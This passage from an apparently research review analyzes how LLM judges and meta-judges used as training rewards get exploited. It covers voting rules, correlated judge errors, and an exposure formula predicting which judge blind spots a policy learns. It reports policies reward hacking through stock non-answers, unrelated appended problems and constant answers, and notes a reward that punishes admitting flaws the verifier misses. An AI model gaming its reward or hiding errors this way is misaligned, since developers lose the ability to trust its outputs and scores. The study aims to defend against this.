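Averaging k judgments reduces the noise by a factor of the square root of k but leaves the bias, b, unchanged. An exploit is an answer with a high b, so averaging more judgments does not change its expected score or which answer has the highest expected score. Adding the scores instead of averaging them multiplies them all by k, but GRPO cancels that factor when it divides by the group's standard deviation.

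Suppose an honest answer deserves a 6 and gets a 6 on average. An exploit deserves a 3, but the judge's bias adds 4 points, so it averages 7. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2, the exploit beats the honest answer in about 64% of comparisons that use one judgment of each answer. With 8 judgments each, it wins about 84% of the time, and with 32, about 98%. The extra compute makes the reward more consistent, so the policy can learn the exploit from fewer samples.

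The argument from varied principles has the same problem. An exploit that satisfies only one criterion in ten earns less than one that satisfies them all, but this also holds when each answer gets a single judgment. The policy is still scored on all those criteria over thousands of answers, and it learns from the average. Writing varied principles may well make a judge harder to game, but sampling many sets of them for each answer adds little further protection.

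Noise matters more in best-of-N selection, where the system picks a winner once and cannot average out errors over later steps. If 16 answers are equally good and the judge has no bias, the winner's score will be about 1.8 standard deviations too high through luck. Averaging 16 judgments per answer cuts that to about 0.4. This is one reason a gain in best-of-N may not carry over to reinforcement learning, where random errors mostly slow training.

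*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the opposite mistake, where a judge rejects good answers. The systematic rejections carried over to the trained model. When judges shared a doubt, the model learned to refuse, and a jury of judges did not remove the doubt.

### Combining rules that change what pays

Unlike averaging, majority voting pushes the result towards the judge's most common verdict. If each of five independent judgments is wrong 30% of the time, their majority is wrong only 16% of the time. If each is wrong 90% of the time, as with an exploit that nearly always works, the majority is wrong 99% of the time. The table shows how often an answer would pass under a majority rule and under a stricter rule that requires all five judgments to accept it.

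| Kind of answer | One judgment accepts | Majority of five accepts | All five accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak exploit | 30% | 16% | 0.2% |
| Moderate exploit | 40% | 32% | 1% |
| Good exploit | 60% | 68% | 8% |
| Near-certain exploit | 90% | 99% | 59% |
| Honest, correct answer | 95% | 99.9% | 77% |

Voting can therefore protect a policy from exploits that fool the judge less than half the time. Suppose the policy honestly solves a hard problem in 35% of attempts, and the judge always grades its honest attempts correctly. With single judgments, a stock reply that fools the judge 40% of the time would get a higher average reward than honest attempts. With a majority vote of five, the stock reply succeeds only 32% of the time, so honest attempts get the higher average reward. If the reply fooled the judge 60% of the time, voting would increase its advantage over honest attempts.

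Requiring all five judgments to agree, or taking the lowest of several scores, more heavily penalizes exploits that work only some of the time. An exploit that gets scores of 9, 9, 9 and 2 averages 7.25 and beats an honest answer that always gets 7. Under the minimum rule, it gets 2 and loses. Good answers also fail more often, as the last row of the table shows, and the rule doesn't stop an exploit that gets a 9 every time. If all the judgments come from one model, their disagreement measures only that model's uncertainty, which can be low even when the model is wrong.

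Taking the minimum can create new ways to game the reward, depending on which scores it is taken over. Scoring a solution by its lowest-scoring step let the Qwen process reward model give full marks to a single stock sentence. Kim and colleagues found that averaging the step scores selected better answers than taking the minimum.

Filtering, as in DeepSeek-GRM, changes the expected reward in another way. Suppose the judge misses an exploit in 80% of its judgments and scores the response 9, but detects it in the other 20% and scores it 3. The plain average is 7.8. A perfect filter that keeps the best 16 of 32 judgments would keep all of the roughly six low scores and about ten high ones, for an average of about 6.6. An honest response that scored 7 would then win. A filter that favored the confident, mistaken critiques would instead raise the average to 9. The protection therefore depends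 on how well the meta model identifies good judgments, and in training the policy would be optimizing against that model too.

Researchers tested several of these rules on ordinary reward models before judges wrote out their reasoning. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to combine the scores of an ensemble, a group of reward models that score the same answer. The simplest took the mean. Worst-case optimization took the lowest score, and uncertainty-weighted optimization took the mean minus a penalty that grew with the models' disagreement.

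An ensemble almost always beat a single reward model under any of the three rules. The rules differed when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In best-of-N selection, taking the mean then led to overoptimization, while the two cautious rules showed none in searches of up to 12,500 answers. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization, but to remove it completely Coste and colleagues also had to add a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy. That penalty limits optimization pressure directly, so the ensemble was only partly responsible for the result.

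Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested an ensemble that uses fewer computing resources, a single model with three separate output layers. Policies trained against it reached gold scores similar to those of policies trained against three full reward models. Both ensembles did better than a single reward model, which produced the usual rise and fall in the policy's gold score.

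### Whether different judges make different mistakes

Supporters of sampling can accept all of this and reply that the judgments should come from different models. In the notation above, each judge would then have its own bias b, and if these biases were independent, they would average out like noise. How well this works depends on how independent the biases are.

The usual measure is the effective number of judges. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

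effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With no correlation this equals k. With any positive correlation it can never exceed 1/ρ, however many judges join.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven developers. Most of the tests used natural language inference, in which the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another. On the main dataset, the average correlation was 0.39 and the effective number was 2.2. At that correlation, the effective number would stay below 2.6 however many judges were added. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone and about 94% expected from independent voters with the same individual error rates. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

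Weighting the judges' votes by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting, even when Kohli gave the weighting methods the correct answers. Asking the judges to reason first changed the result little. The items came from a collection known for human disagreement, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most human annotators rejected. But the effective number was also about 2 on a set of RewardBench comparisons, which are much closer to grading.

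Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that weaker judges made somewhat more independent errors than strong ones. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three current models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91 to 93% of the time on RewardBench, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges. At that accuracy and correlation, when one of them is wrong, each of the others is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with about 8% if their errors were independent.

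Choosing another company's model therefore added little independence. Mixing strong and weak models added more, because the errors of a frontier model and a small open one had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five open judges to six frontier judges doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, below the 93.3% that the three current models reached on their own. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed group had the highest accuracy, at 71.3%. A developer may have to give up some accuracy to get judges that make different errors.

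It is uncertain how far this applies to a policy in training. These correlations come from ordinary answers, and two judges that err on the same hard comparison may not be vulnerable to the same exploit. Judges that rarely err together on ordinary answers may also share an exploit. Hossain and colleagues describe "vulnerable-subgroup failure", in which errors concentrate within one group of judges. The measured correlation can then fall while majority decisions become less reliable. A policy that learned to exploit six judges out of ten would produce this pattern, and a low correlation measured before training would not have predicted it.

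### A panel as the training reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested a mixed panel of evaluators as the reward in training. A policy had already learned to hack a reward based on its own evaluation of its answers. The researchers then replaced that single evaluator with four: the policy itself, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward was the average of the log probabilities that the four evaluators assigned to the word "Yes" when asked about the solution.

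The reward curve became noticeably smoother, as expected from averaging, but the policy still hacked the reward. It appeared to have found strategies that worked on all the evaluators. The hacking succeeded even though the reward averaged the logarithms of the evaluators' probabilities, so that one very low score could sharply reduce an answer's reward. If three evaluators put the probability at 0.9 and the fourth at 0.01, an ordinary average is 0.68, while averaging the logarithms is equivalent to a probability of about 0.29.

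These judges were small models that gave their verdicts without reasoning first, so a panel of strong reasoning judges might take longer to game. The policy was also one of the judges, which may have made its task easier. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows how badly voting can fail when training can change the voters. A small model was rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers to the same question. By step 846 it was answering 0 to unrelated science problems and receiving full reward, even though its working still contained the correct results. Freezing the judges prevents them from changing in this way, but the policy still learned to satisfy the three frozen evaluators in the mixed panel of four.

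## The view that judgments should themselves be judged

DeepSeek-GRM's meta reward model only chose which judgments to add up. Other researchers use a meta-judge to train the judge itself.

Proponents of this view want judgments to be judged because developers usually reward a judge only for matching known scores or known winners, as with DeepSeek-GRM, and that reward does not depend on the judge's reasons. A judge can earn full reward even if it reaches the right score for a bad reason, or invents a fault in an answer that has a different, real fault. This does no visible harm on a fixed test set. It might do harm in policy training, because a judge that picked the better answer for its bullet points may also favour a worse answer with bullet points, and a policy can learn to produce bullet points very easily.

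Supporters also argue that checking a critique is easier than writing one. If a critique claims that line 12 of a proof divides by zero, the checker can go straight to line 12, while the critic had to search the whole proof without knowing whether it contained an error.

### One model in three roles

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) was an early attempt at this, using one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as actor, judge and meta-judge. The actor wrote seven answers to each prompt. The judge graded each answer 11 times on a five-point scale, and the average became the answer's score. The meta-judge compared pairs of judgments of the answer whose grades varied most, reading each pair in both orders. Training then made the higher-scoring answers and the preferred judgments more likely. The cycle ran four times, but only the first two rounds trained the judge.

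The model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9% to 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark graded by a GPT-4 model. The same procedure without the meta-judge reached 35.5%, so the meta-judge accounts for about four of the 16.5 percentage points gained.

Direct tests of the judge were less encouraging. After four rounds, it agreed with GPT-4 on 57.4% of 170 pairs of answers, compared with 53.0% without the meta-judge and 56.0% for the original model. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about seven points either way. Agreement with human rankings improved at first, but this did not last.

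The meta-judge drifted quickly. It preferred the judgment that gave the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. When two judgments gave the same score, its preference for the one it read first rose from 48% to 88%. By then, its choices had little to do with the quality of the reasoning. The judge's average grade climbed from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from very good ones.

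The model learned to judge from a small set of human-ranked answers before the first round, but training used no human labels after that. The actor, judge and meta-judge all changed together, so nothing kept the standard for judging fixed.

### Training a verifier to find real faults

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) built a much more complete system for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. A model can reach a correct answer through faulty steps, so they trained a judge, which they called a verifier, to grade proofs without a reference solution.

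They collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs, and an earlier DeepSeek model wrote and repeatedly revised candidate proofs. Mathematical experts graded a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof got 0. The verifier learned by reinforcement learning to write an analysis that lists the faults in a proof and ends with a score. If the experts' score is s and the verifier's is s′, its reward is

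R_format · (1 − |s′ − s|)

where R_format is 1 if the analysis has the required layout and 0 otherwise.

This reward has the weakness described above. When a proof deserves a 0, the verifier earns full reward for giving it a 0, even if every fault it lists is imaginary. Shao and colleagues therefore added a meta-verifier, which checks whether the listed faults really exist and whether they justify the score under the grading rules. To train it, experts graded the verifier's analyses on the same scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the meta-verifier learned to predict their grades by reinforcement learning. Its quality score, R_meta, then became a third factor in the verifier's reward:

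R_format · (1 − |s′ − s|) · R_meta

Because the factors multiply, an accurate score cannot make up for a bad analysis. A verifier that correctly scores a flawed proof 0 but gives a made-up reason now gets no reward if the meta-verifier detects this. One that identifies the real flaw but scores the proof 0.5 can still get a reward of 0.5. The training data for this stage also included the experts' grades of analyses, so one model learned to grade both proofs and analyses.

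On proofs held out from training, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. Shao and colleagues measured that quality with the same meta-verifier that had supplied the reward, so 0.96 is the training judge's score, with no gold judge's score for comparison. The rise could reflect better analyses, or training that produced analyses the meta-verifier overrates.

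Meta-verification did not make the verifier's scores more accurate on the held-out proofs. In its simplest form, the reward for the model that writes the proofs is the verifier's score, so any benefit to that model had to come from something other than better accuracy. The scores might have become harder to exploit in ways that a fixed test does not reveal, or the model might have benefited from the written analyses.

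The training of the proof generator makes direct use of such analyses. The generator writes a proof followed by an assessment of its own proof, in the verifier's format. The verifier then grades the proof and also checks the self-assessment, and the two count for 76% and 24% of the reward:

R = R_format · (0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · R_meta)

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof and s′ is the generator's own score for it. A worthless proof presented as correct earns nothing. The same proof with an accurate account of its faults earns 0.24, a proof with minor errors and an accurate account earns 0.62, and a correct proof that the generator rates as correct earns 1. The reward therefore favors finding and repairing faults before the generator finishes.

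This only works for flaws that the verifier detects. Suppose a proof has a fatal flaw that the verifier misses, so the proof gets a score of 1. The generator can earn the full reward of 1 if it also claims that the proof is correct, but it earns only 0.76 if it admits the flaw and gives itself a 0. The reward therefore discourages honesty about errors that the verifier misses. Each round of training started the generator from the verifier's weights, so the two models may well miss the same errors.

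### Labelling new proofs without experts

As the generator improved, its remaining errors became subtler and took experts longer to find. To keep improving the verifier, Shao and colleagues needed new labels for these harder proofs, so they automated the labelling.

The verifier generates n independent analyses of each proof. For every analysis that reports a fault, the system runs m meta-verifications, and the analysis counts as valid if a majority of them confirm the fault. If at least k of the analyses that gave the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label. If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, the proof gets a 1. Otherwise, the system discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

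This combines two kinds of extra compute. Repeated verification raises the chance of finding a subtle fault but also produces more false alarms, which meta-verification removes. Suppose that one analysis finds a particular fault only 10% of the time, and that an analysis of a correct proof invents a fault 5% of the time. With 64 analyses, at least one will almost certainly find the real fault, but about 96% of correct proofs will also draw at least one false alarm. If the majority vote confirms every real fault and 5% of invented ones, the rule requires two valid analyses, all errors are independent, and every reported fault leads to the same score, then the labels are as follows.

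| Kind of proof | Labelled flawed | Discarded or sent to an expert | Labelled correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1% | 14% | 85% |
| Flawed, with a 10% chance that one analysis finds the fault | 99% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Flawed, but no analysis ever finds the fault | 1% | 14% | 85% |

The middle row shows why the method is attractive. A verifier that misses a fault nine times out of ten can still correctly label the proof as faulty, and training on that label can teach it to find such faults in a single attempt. The danger is in the bottom row, where the verifier never finds the fault, so the system labels the proof as correct and trains the next verifier to accept it.

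This procedure replaced all human labelling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues reported that its labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks, but gave no rate of agreement.

The best evidence that the verifier stayed reliable comes from competitions in which experts graded the final proofs. For each problem, the system generated 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, then revised the highest-scoring proofs until one passed all 64 checks or it reached 16 rounds. It fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with the best human score of 90. Every problem that experts judged fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks.

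That result is impressive because a search for proofs that pass 64 checks would also find proofs that merely fool the verifier. But the three competitions had only 24 problems in total. Shao and colleagues also did not train a comparison system without meta-verification, so the result supports the design as a whole but can't show how much of the success came from checking the judgments.

### Right for the wrong reasons

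Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, studied how a judge's reasons affect a policy, using everyday requests as well as mathematics. In one example, a person is upset about a bad presentation, and the judge correctly prefers a kind answer to a clinical one but cites a bulleted list as the reason. The researchers call this spurious correctness and measure it as the share of a judge's correct verdicts whose explanation misses the decisive reason.

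Lai and colleagues first compared two judges with almost the same accuracy. On one benchmark, RRM-32B was right 74.7% of the time and Qwen3-14B 74.1%, and on two others they were within a point of each other. But 59% of RRM's correct verdicts on the first benchmark rested on the wrong reasons, compared with 40% of Qwen's. They then trained the same small policy against each judge. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained against Qwen kept improving on outside tests while the one trained against RRM collapsed. Because the judges also differ in size and training, this comparison cannot prove that bad reasons caused the collapse.

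The next experiment was better controlled. Lai and colleagues trained judges with 8 and 14 billion parameters in two ways. The ordinary method rewarded a judge for a correct verdict. Their own method, R-Align, also required a meta-judge to find that the judge's explanation matched a reference. They then used each judge to provide the reward for training a policy that started from Qwen3-8B. The table shows each judge's accuracy and spurious correctness on the first benchmark, followed by the policy's average over all eight tests and over the three mathematics and science tests.

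| Judge used as the reward | Judge's accuracy | Spurious correctness | Policy, all eight tests | Policy, mathematics and science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 53.9 | 68.7 |
| 8B, no extra training | 72.9 | 45.8 | 58.1 | 67.4 |
| 8B, rewarded for verdicts | 72.9 | 44.6 | 57.6 | 63.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 73.1 | 34.6 | 59.7 | 66.2 |
| 14B, no extra training | 74.1 | 40.0 | 59.1 | 66.6 |
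| 14B, rewarded for verdicts | 75.5 | 46.9 | 59.4 | 65.8 |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.3 | 29.2 | 61.7 | 68.0 |

Rewarding the 14B judge only for its verdicts made it slightly more accurate, but more of its correct verdicts had the wrong reasons. R-Align improved both accuracy and reasoning, and policies trained against its judges scored about two points higher overall than those trained against the ordinary judges. Most of the overall improvement over the starting policy came from chat benchmarks graded by another language model, so some of it may reflect preferences that language models share.

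The mathematics and science tests have known answers, which makes them a better check for reward hacking. With all six judges, the policy scored lower on these tests after training than before. The drop was smaller with R-Align than with ordinary judge training, by 2.6 points for the smaller judge and 2.2 for the larger. But the 8B judge with no extra training caused a smaller drop than the 8B R-Align judge. Two of the three tests are single years of AIME, with 30 problems each, so small differences could be due to chance.

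The policy earns reward only from the verdict, so better explanations can help it only by changing the verdicts. The gains suggest that they did. Lai and colleagues also found that the share of verdicts that were correct for the right reason correlated with the quality of the trained policy at 0.92 to 0.96 across three benchmarks, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy alone. The difference is large, but it comes from only a handful of judges, several of them versions of the same two models.

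The reference explanations are another weakness. Gemini 3 Pro wrote them, usually given only the label for which answer was better. It also served as the meta-judge on the benchmarks, where it gave itself the lowest rate of spurious correctness of any model, between 1.6% and 5.6%. The rate may partly measure how closely a judge's reasoning resembles Gemini's. In a check against human annotators, Gemini scored 0.90 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, but the check covered only 53 judgments. For training, Lai and colleagues replaced Gemini as meta-judge with a cheaper open model, gpt-oss-120b.

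Their benchmark also provides some evidence on whether longer reasoning gives a judge better reasons. With thinking on, spurious correctness on the first benchmark fell from 15.7% to 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 20.5% to 11.7% for GPT-5. But it rose from 24.9% to 29.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and also rose on the other two benchmarks.

### A critique compared with a vote

A developer with spare compute could use it to critique one judgment or to collect more independent ones. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tried both. A 32-billion-parameter model checked about 64,000 solutions to math problems step by step, without seeing the correct answers. In the critique method, the model checked a solution, criticized its own check, and merged the two into a final version. In the voting methods, it checked each solution 16 times and took the majority verdict, either on the whole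 solution or on each step. Rahman and colleagues then trained smaller judges on the resulting labels and tested how well those judges found the first wrong step in new solutions. The scores below penalize both missed errors and false alarms, and higher is better.

| How the large model produced the labels | Texts written per solution | Judge that gives only verdicts | Judge that explains each step |
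|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 1 | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One check, critiqued and merged | 3 | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Vote of 16 on the whole solution | 16 | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Vote of 16 on the whole solution, then a critique | 18 | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Vote of 16 on each step | 16 | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| One check with the correct answer supplied | 1 | 66.4 | 63.2 |

Voting on each step improved the labels most, but it used about five times as much text as the critique. The critique still produced more than half of that improvement for the judge that gives only verdicts, and more than a third for the judge that explains each step. Adding a critique after a vote brought almost no improvement, with one judge gaining 0.3 points and the other losing 1.3.

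Rahman and colleagues had the same model write the check and criticize it. They did not train it to criticize, whereas DeepSeek's meta-verifier had learned from expert grades. Their experiment therefore tests whether a model can improve its judgments just by reviewing them, which is harder than improving them with a trained critic.

Rahman and colleagues also used their judges as rewards, but only those trained on the step-by-step votes. With the judge that explains each step, a 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one rewarded for matching the correct answers. That result depended on strict rules for formatting solutions. Without them, the policy learned to end its attempt with an unrelated problem that it could solve. The judge graded the added problem, so the reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps while test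 accuracy fell almost to zero.

All 16 votes behind each label were on honest attempts at the right problem, so the judge learned nothing about this trick from them. A simple rule that allowed only one answer stopped it. A meta-judge that compared each judgment with the original question might also have caught it, but none of these experiments put a meta-judge between the judge and the policy during training.

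### Who checks the checker

The obvious objection to a meta-judge is that it leads to a regress. A judge needs checking because it makes errors that training can exploit, and a meta-judge needs checking for the same reason, since it is also a language model that scores text. Once the meta-judge's score enters the judge's reward, the judge can learn to write whatever the meta-judge wrongly approves, just as a policy can exploit a judge. A third model could check the meta-judge, but it would need checking too, so the chain either goes on forever or stops at a model that nothing has checked.

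In their survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026) expect limited value from layers of language models that judge each other, because the models have similar biases and mostly check whether a judgment is consistent, not whether it is true.

The evidence they reviewed on bias is mixed. In a 2025 study by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, a meta-judge that drew on several judges was about as consistent as a strong single judge when irrelevant features of the input changed. Larger and more varied groups of judges reduced the effect of answer order, but overall consistency sometimes fell slightly. Adding one judge without the bias helped little unless the meta-judge could identify it. Another 2025 study, by Li, Mohamud and colleagues, used meta-judges to discard doubtful judgments and raised the precision of the rest by more than 15% on a difficult benchmark.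 But as Silva and colleagues point out, that test used only 350 judgments. This precision also doesn't measure the quality of the discarded judgments, and a policy in training still needs a reward for those answers.

One reply to the regress is that the work gets easier at each level, so errors shrink. Shao and colleagues say that reviewing reported faults is easier than finding them and that models need fewer training examples to learn it, though they published no measurements of either. The claim is believable for proofs, where a critique can point to a particular line, but less so for open-ended answers. The meta-judge in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* only had to pick the better of two judgments, but after one round of training it nearly always picked the one that gave the higher score.

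Even for proofs, the reply holds only when the judge reports a fault, which a checker can confirm by looking at one place. Confirming that a proof has no faults requires rereading the whole proof, which is as hard as the judge's original task. Reward hacking depends on faults the judge misses, because those are the ones the policy gains from. In DeepSeek's labelling system, meta-verification applies only to analyses that report faults, and repeated verification has to find the faults that a single analysis misses. The reply therefore works against reward hacking only if judges find most faults at least occasionally. It also supports one extra level of judging better than many, since nobody has shown that checking a check of a critique is easier still.

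Another reply is that the chain of judges can end with something other than a language model. The strongest option is a proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle, which checks every step of a formal proof. No further judge of the logic is needed, though someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended problem. Most of what people ask language models to do has no formal version, and there the next best option is human labels. DeepSeek, for example, had experts grade both the proofs and the analyses.

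An anchor of this kind has to cover what the policy eventually writes. Experts graded proofs from the early rounds, but the generator's later proofs were harder and had subtler errors. By the last two rounds, only the quality checks still tied the labels to human judgment. People can also be biased or fooled, so human labels stop the regress only where the people are reliable. The weak anchor in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, a set of human rankings used once at the beginning, did not prevent drift even for two rounds.

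The most practical reply is to accept that no level is perfect and add levels only while the improvement justifies the extra compute. If each added level catches half of the remaining errors, the share of bad answers wrongly accepted falls from 8% to 4%, then 2%, then 1%, and a developer would soon find better uses for the compute. This stopping rule is sensible when the judge only has to rank chatbots or choose among a few answers. It is less safe for training, where the policy searches for the remaining errors and repeats the ones that raise its reward.

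It also requires that smaller gains mean fewer remaining errors. In the experiments by Rahman and colleagues, adding a critique after a vote of 16 changed almost nothing. The vote may have already removed most of the errors a check could find, or the critic, being the same model, may have been unable to detect the rest. The gain would be small either way, so distinguishing these explanations requires an independent standard, and the judges trained on those labels still scored well below 70, so many errors remained.

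## The view that blind spots, not effort, decide what gets exploited

The three views so far all assume that a judge with more compute will make fewer of the errors that matter in training. Sceptics doubt this because a test set measures the judge's average error rate, while training reinforces whichever bad answers the judge rewards. They therefore care more about the judge's blind spots, the kinds of bad answer it reliably accepts.

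A more accurate judge can be a worse reward if it always accepts one stock reply. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of bad answers and rejects 20% of good ones at random. A good answer is then rewarded 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, whatever it looks like, so the policy can gain only by being right more often. Now suppose a more careful judge is wrong about only 1% of a test set but always accepts the stock reply. On a problem that the policy solves in 35% of its attempts, the stock reply earns almost three times as much reward on average as trying to solve it.

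On this view, extra compute helps only if it removes the blind spot. Sampling more votes from the same judge does not remove it, because averaging leaves in place any bias the votes share. Longer reasoning might remove it, but a judge that cannot recognize a certain kind of bad answer may still accept it after reasoning for longer.

### How a policy finds a blind spot

Lyu and colleagues tested this view most directly. GRPO can reinforce a bad answer only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it, so they multiplied the two rates together. They called the result exposure, which is the number of rewarded exploits to expect per training step at the start:

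exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the flaw × judge's false-positive rate for that flaw

In one run, the policy wrote 256 responses per step. About 2.1% of the starting policy's responses were an empty assurance that the answer was right, and the judge accepted 61% of these. This gave an exposure of 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or about 3.3 rewarded responses per step. Another 0.6% merely claimed that a proof existed, and the judge accepted 90% of these, for an exposure of about 1.4. The policy began to exploit the empty assurance at step 60, even though the judge accepted claims of a proof at a higher rate.

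The policy was a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The judge only had to compare each answer with a reference answer. A rule-based checker was the gold judge, and its verdicts were not used as rewards. The flaws were 14 kinds of trivial non-answer that had fooled judges in earlier work.

On its own, the policy almost never wrote these non-answers, which appeared in only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses. Lyu and colleagues therefore added them to the examples in a short round of fine-tuning, where each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the total. They rotated these percentages across three starting policies so that how often each kind appeared did not depend on how easily it fooled the judge.

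The researchers then ran GRPO 36 times with seven judges. Twenty-four runs covered every combination of four judges, hard or easy problems, and the three starting policies. Nine runs tested three more judges on hard problems, and three control runs used policies with no planted flaws. The researchers recorded every exposure before training. They counted a flaw as exploited once the share of wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

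The policy exploited flaws in 12 runs, and in all 12 it started with the flaw that had the highest exposure. That flaw had the highest false-positive rate in only six of those runs, and was the one the policy wrote most often in only two. In five runs, it ranked first on neither measure.

Lyu and colleagues also measured how well each score separated exploited flaws from unexploited ones in the 24 runs with the first four judges. They used AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen exploited flaw above a randomly chosen unexploited one, where guessing gives 0.5. Exposure scored 0.974, the false-positive rate alone 0.937, and the policy's frequency alone 0.847. Static accuracy scored 0.379, so exploitation was, if anything, more common where the judge had higher static accuracy. The comparison puts static accuracy at somewhat of a disadvantage, because it has only one value for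 each judge and set of problems and so cannot rank the flaws within a run. The false-positive rate did nearly as well as exposure, which shows that testing a judge on the right kinds of bad answer already reveals a lot about which flaws get exploited.

Ten further runs tested predictions recorded in advance. In six of them, Lyu and colleagues planted just two flaws, in 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples, and chose each pair so that exposure and one of its two factors predicted different flaws. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited flaw in all six. In the other four runs, a simple rule blocked one flaw. Exposure correctly predicted the next exploited flaw in three of these four runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none. When the rule blocked a flaw that the policy had exploited first in an earlier run, the policy started exploiting another only 10 or 20 steps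 later than it had started in that earlier run. Patching a judge one flaw at a time may therefore give little protection.

### Why exploitation needed hard problems

GRPO's comparison within each group explains why the policies exploited the judges only on hard problems. A non-answer gains only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other responses. If q is the share of all responses that the judge accepts, the expected advantage of a flaw is proportional to

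(false-positive rate − q) / √(q(1 − q))

In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted roughly 20% of responses to hard problems and 64% of responses to easy ones. For a flaw that the judge accepts 61% of the time, this formula gives about +1.0 on hard problems and −0.06 on easy ones, so GRPO would quickly make the same non-answer more common on hard problems and slightly less common on easy ones. On easy problems, flaws with an exposure as high as 9.4 never spread.

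The formula also explains the failed prediction in the blocking test. The flaw with the highest exposure had a false-positive rate of 30%, but the judge was already accepting 26% of all responses, so exploiting it offered almost no gain. An imperfect judge can therefore be safe if it accepts exploits less often than ordinary attempts. But fewer ordinary attempts succeed on harder tasks, so the false-positive rate has to be lower.

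Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. Before a flaw took hold, the policy had collected between 234 and 804 rewards for it. If a flaw takes hold after about 300 rewards, it needs about 100 steps at an exposure of 3 and about 200 at an exposure of 1.5. The starting time should then be inversely proportional to exposure, which would give a slope of −1 on a log-log plot. The measured slope was −1.03. Individual runs deviate from this pattern because the policy writes a flaw more often as it earns reward for it.

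If longer reasoning halved a judge's false-positive rate for a flaw, exploitation should take about twice as long to start. Longer reasoning would prevent exploitation only if it pushed that rate below the judge's acceptance rate for ordinary responses.

In three of the six runs with two planted flaws, the other flaw later replaced the one that spread first, so exposure at the start does not show where a run will end. Once the first flaw fills most of a group, the group's average acceptance rate rises to that flaw's own rate, and only a flaw that the judge accepts more often can still gain. In one pair, the judge accepted the first flaw 69% of the time and its replacement 86% of the time. How often the policy writes a flaw matters a great deal early in training, but the flaw the judge accepts most often can still take over later if the policy keeps writing it occasionally.

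### Which of these judges reasoned

The study's appendix gives the settings for every judge. Two of the first four were reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained on R1's written reasoning. Policies exploited both. The table covers the three runs on hard problems for each of the four judges.

| Judge | Most tokens it could write | Static accuracy | Runs with exploitation |
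|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Verifier, 1.5B (reasoning) | 2,048 | 0.979 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B (reasoning) | 2,048 | 0.933 | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | 1,024 | 0.967 | 3 of 3 |
| xVerify, 0.5B | 16 | 0.985 | 0 of 3 |

xVerify, the smallest of the four judges, had almost no room to write and was the only one that no policy exploited. It is a specialist trained to compare answers with references, and it accepted each of the 14 non-answers on at most 0.4% of problems. This fits the sceptics' view well, but it does not show that reasoning is useless, because both reasoning judges were small and no judge was run with its reasoning both on and off.

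The two reasoning judges are also related, because R1-Distill-Verifier is a version of the other with extra training in checking answers. It was more accurate than the original, but it accepted one of the non-answers on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original, and another on 61%, compared with 37%. Both had the same reasoning limit, so something else made the blind spots worse. The extra training is the likely cause, although the two judges also had different prompts.

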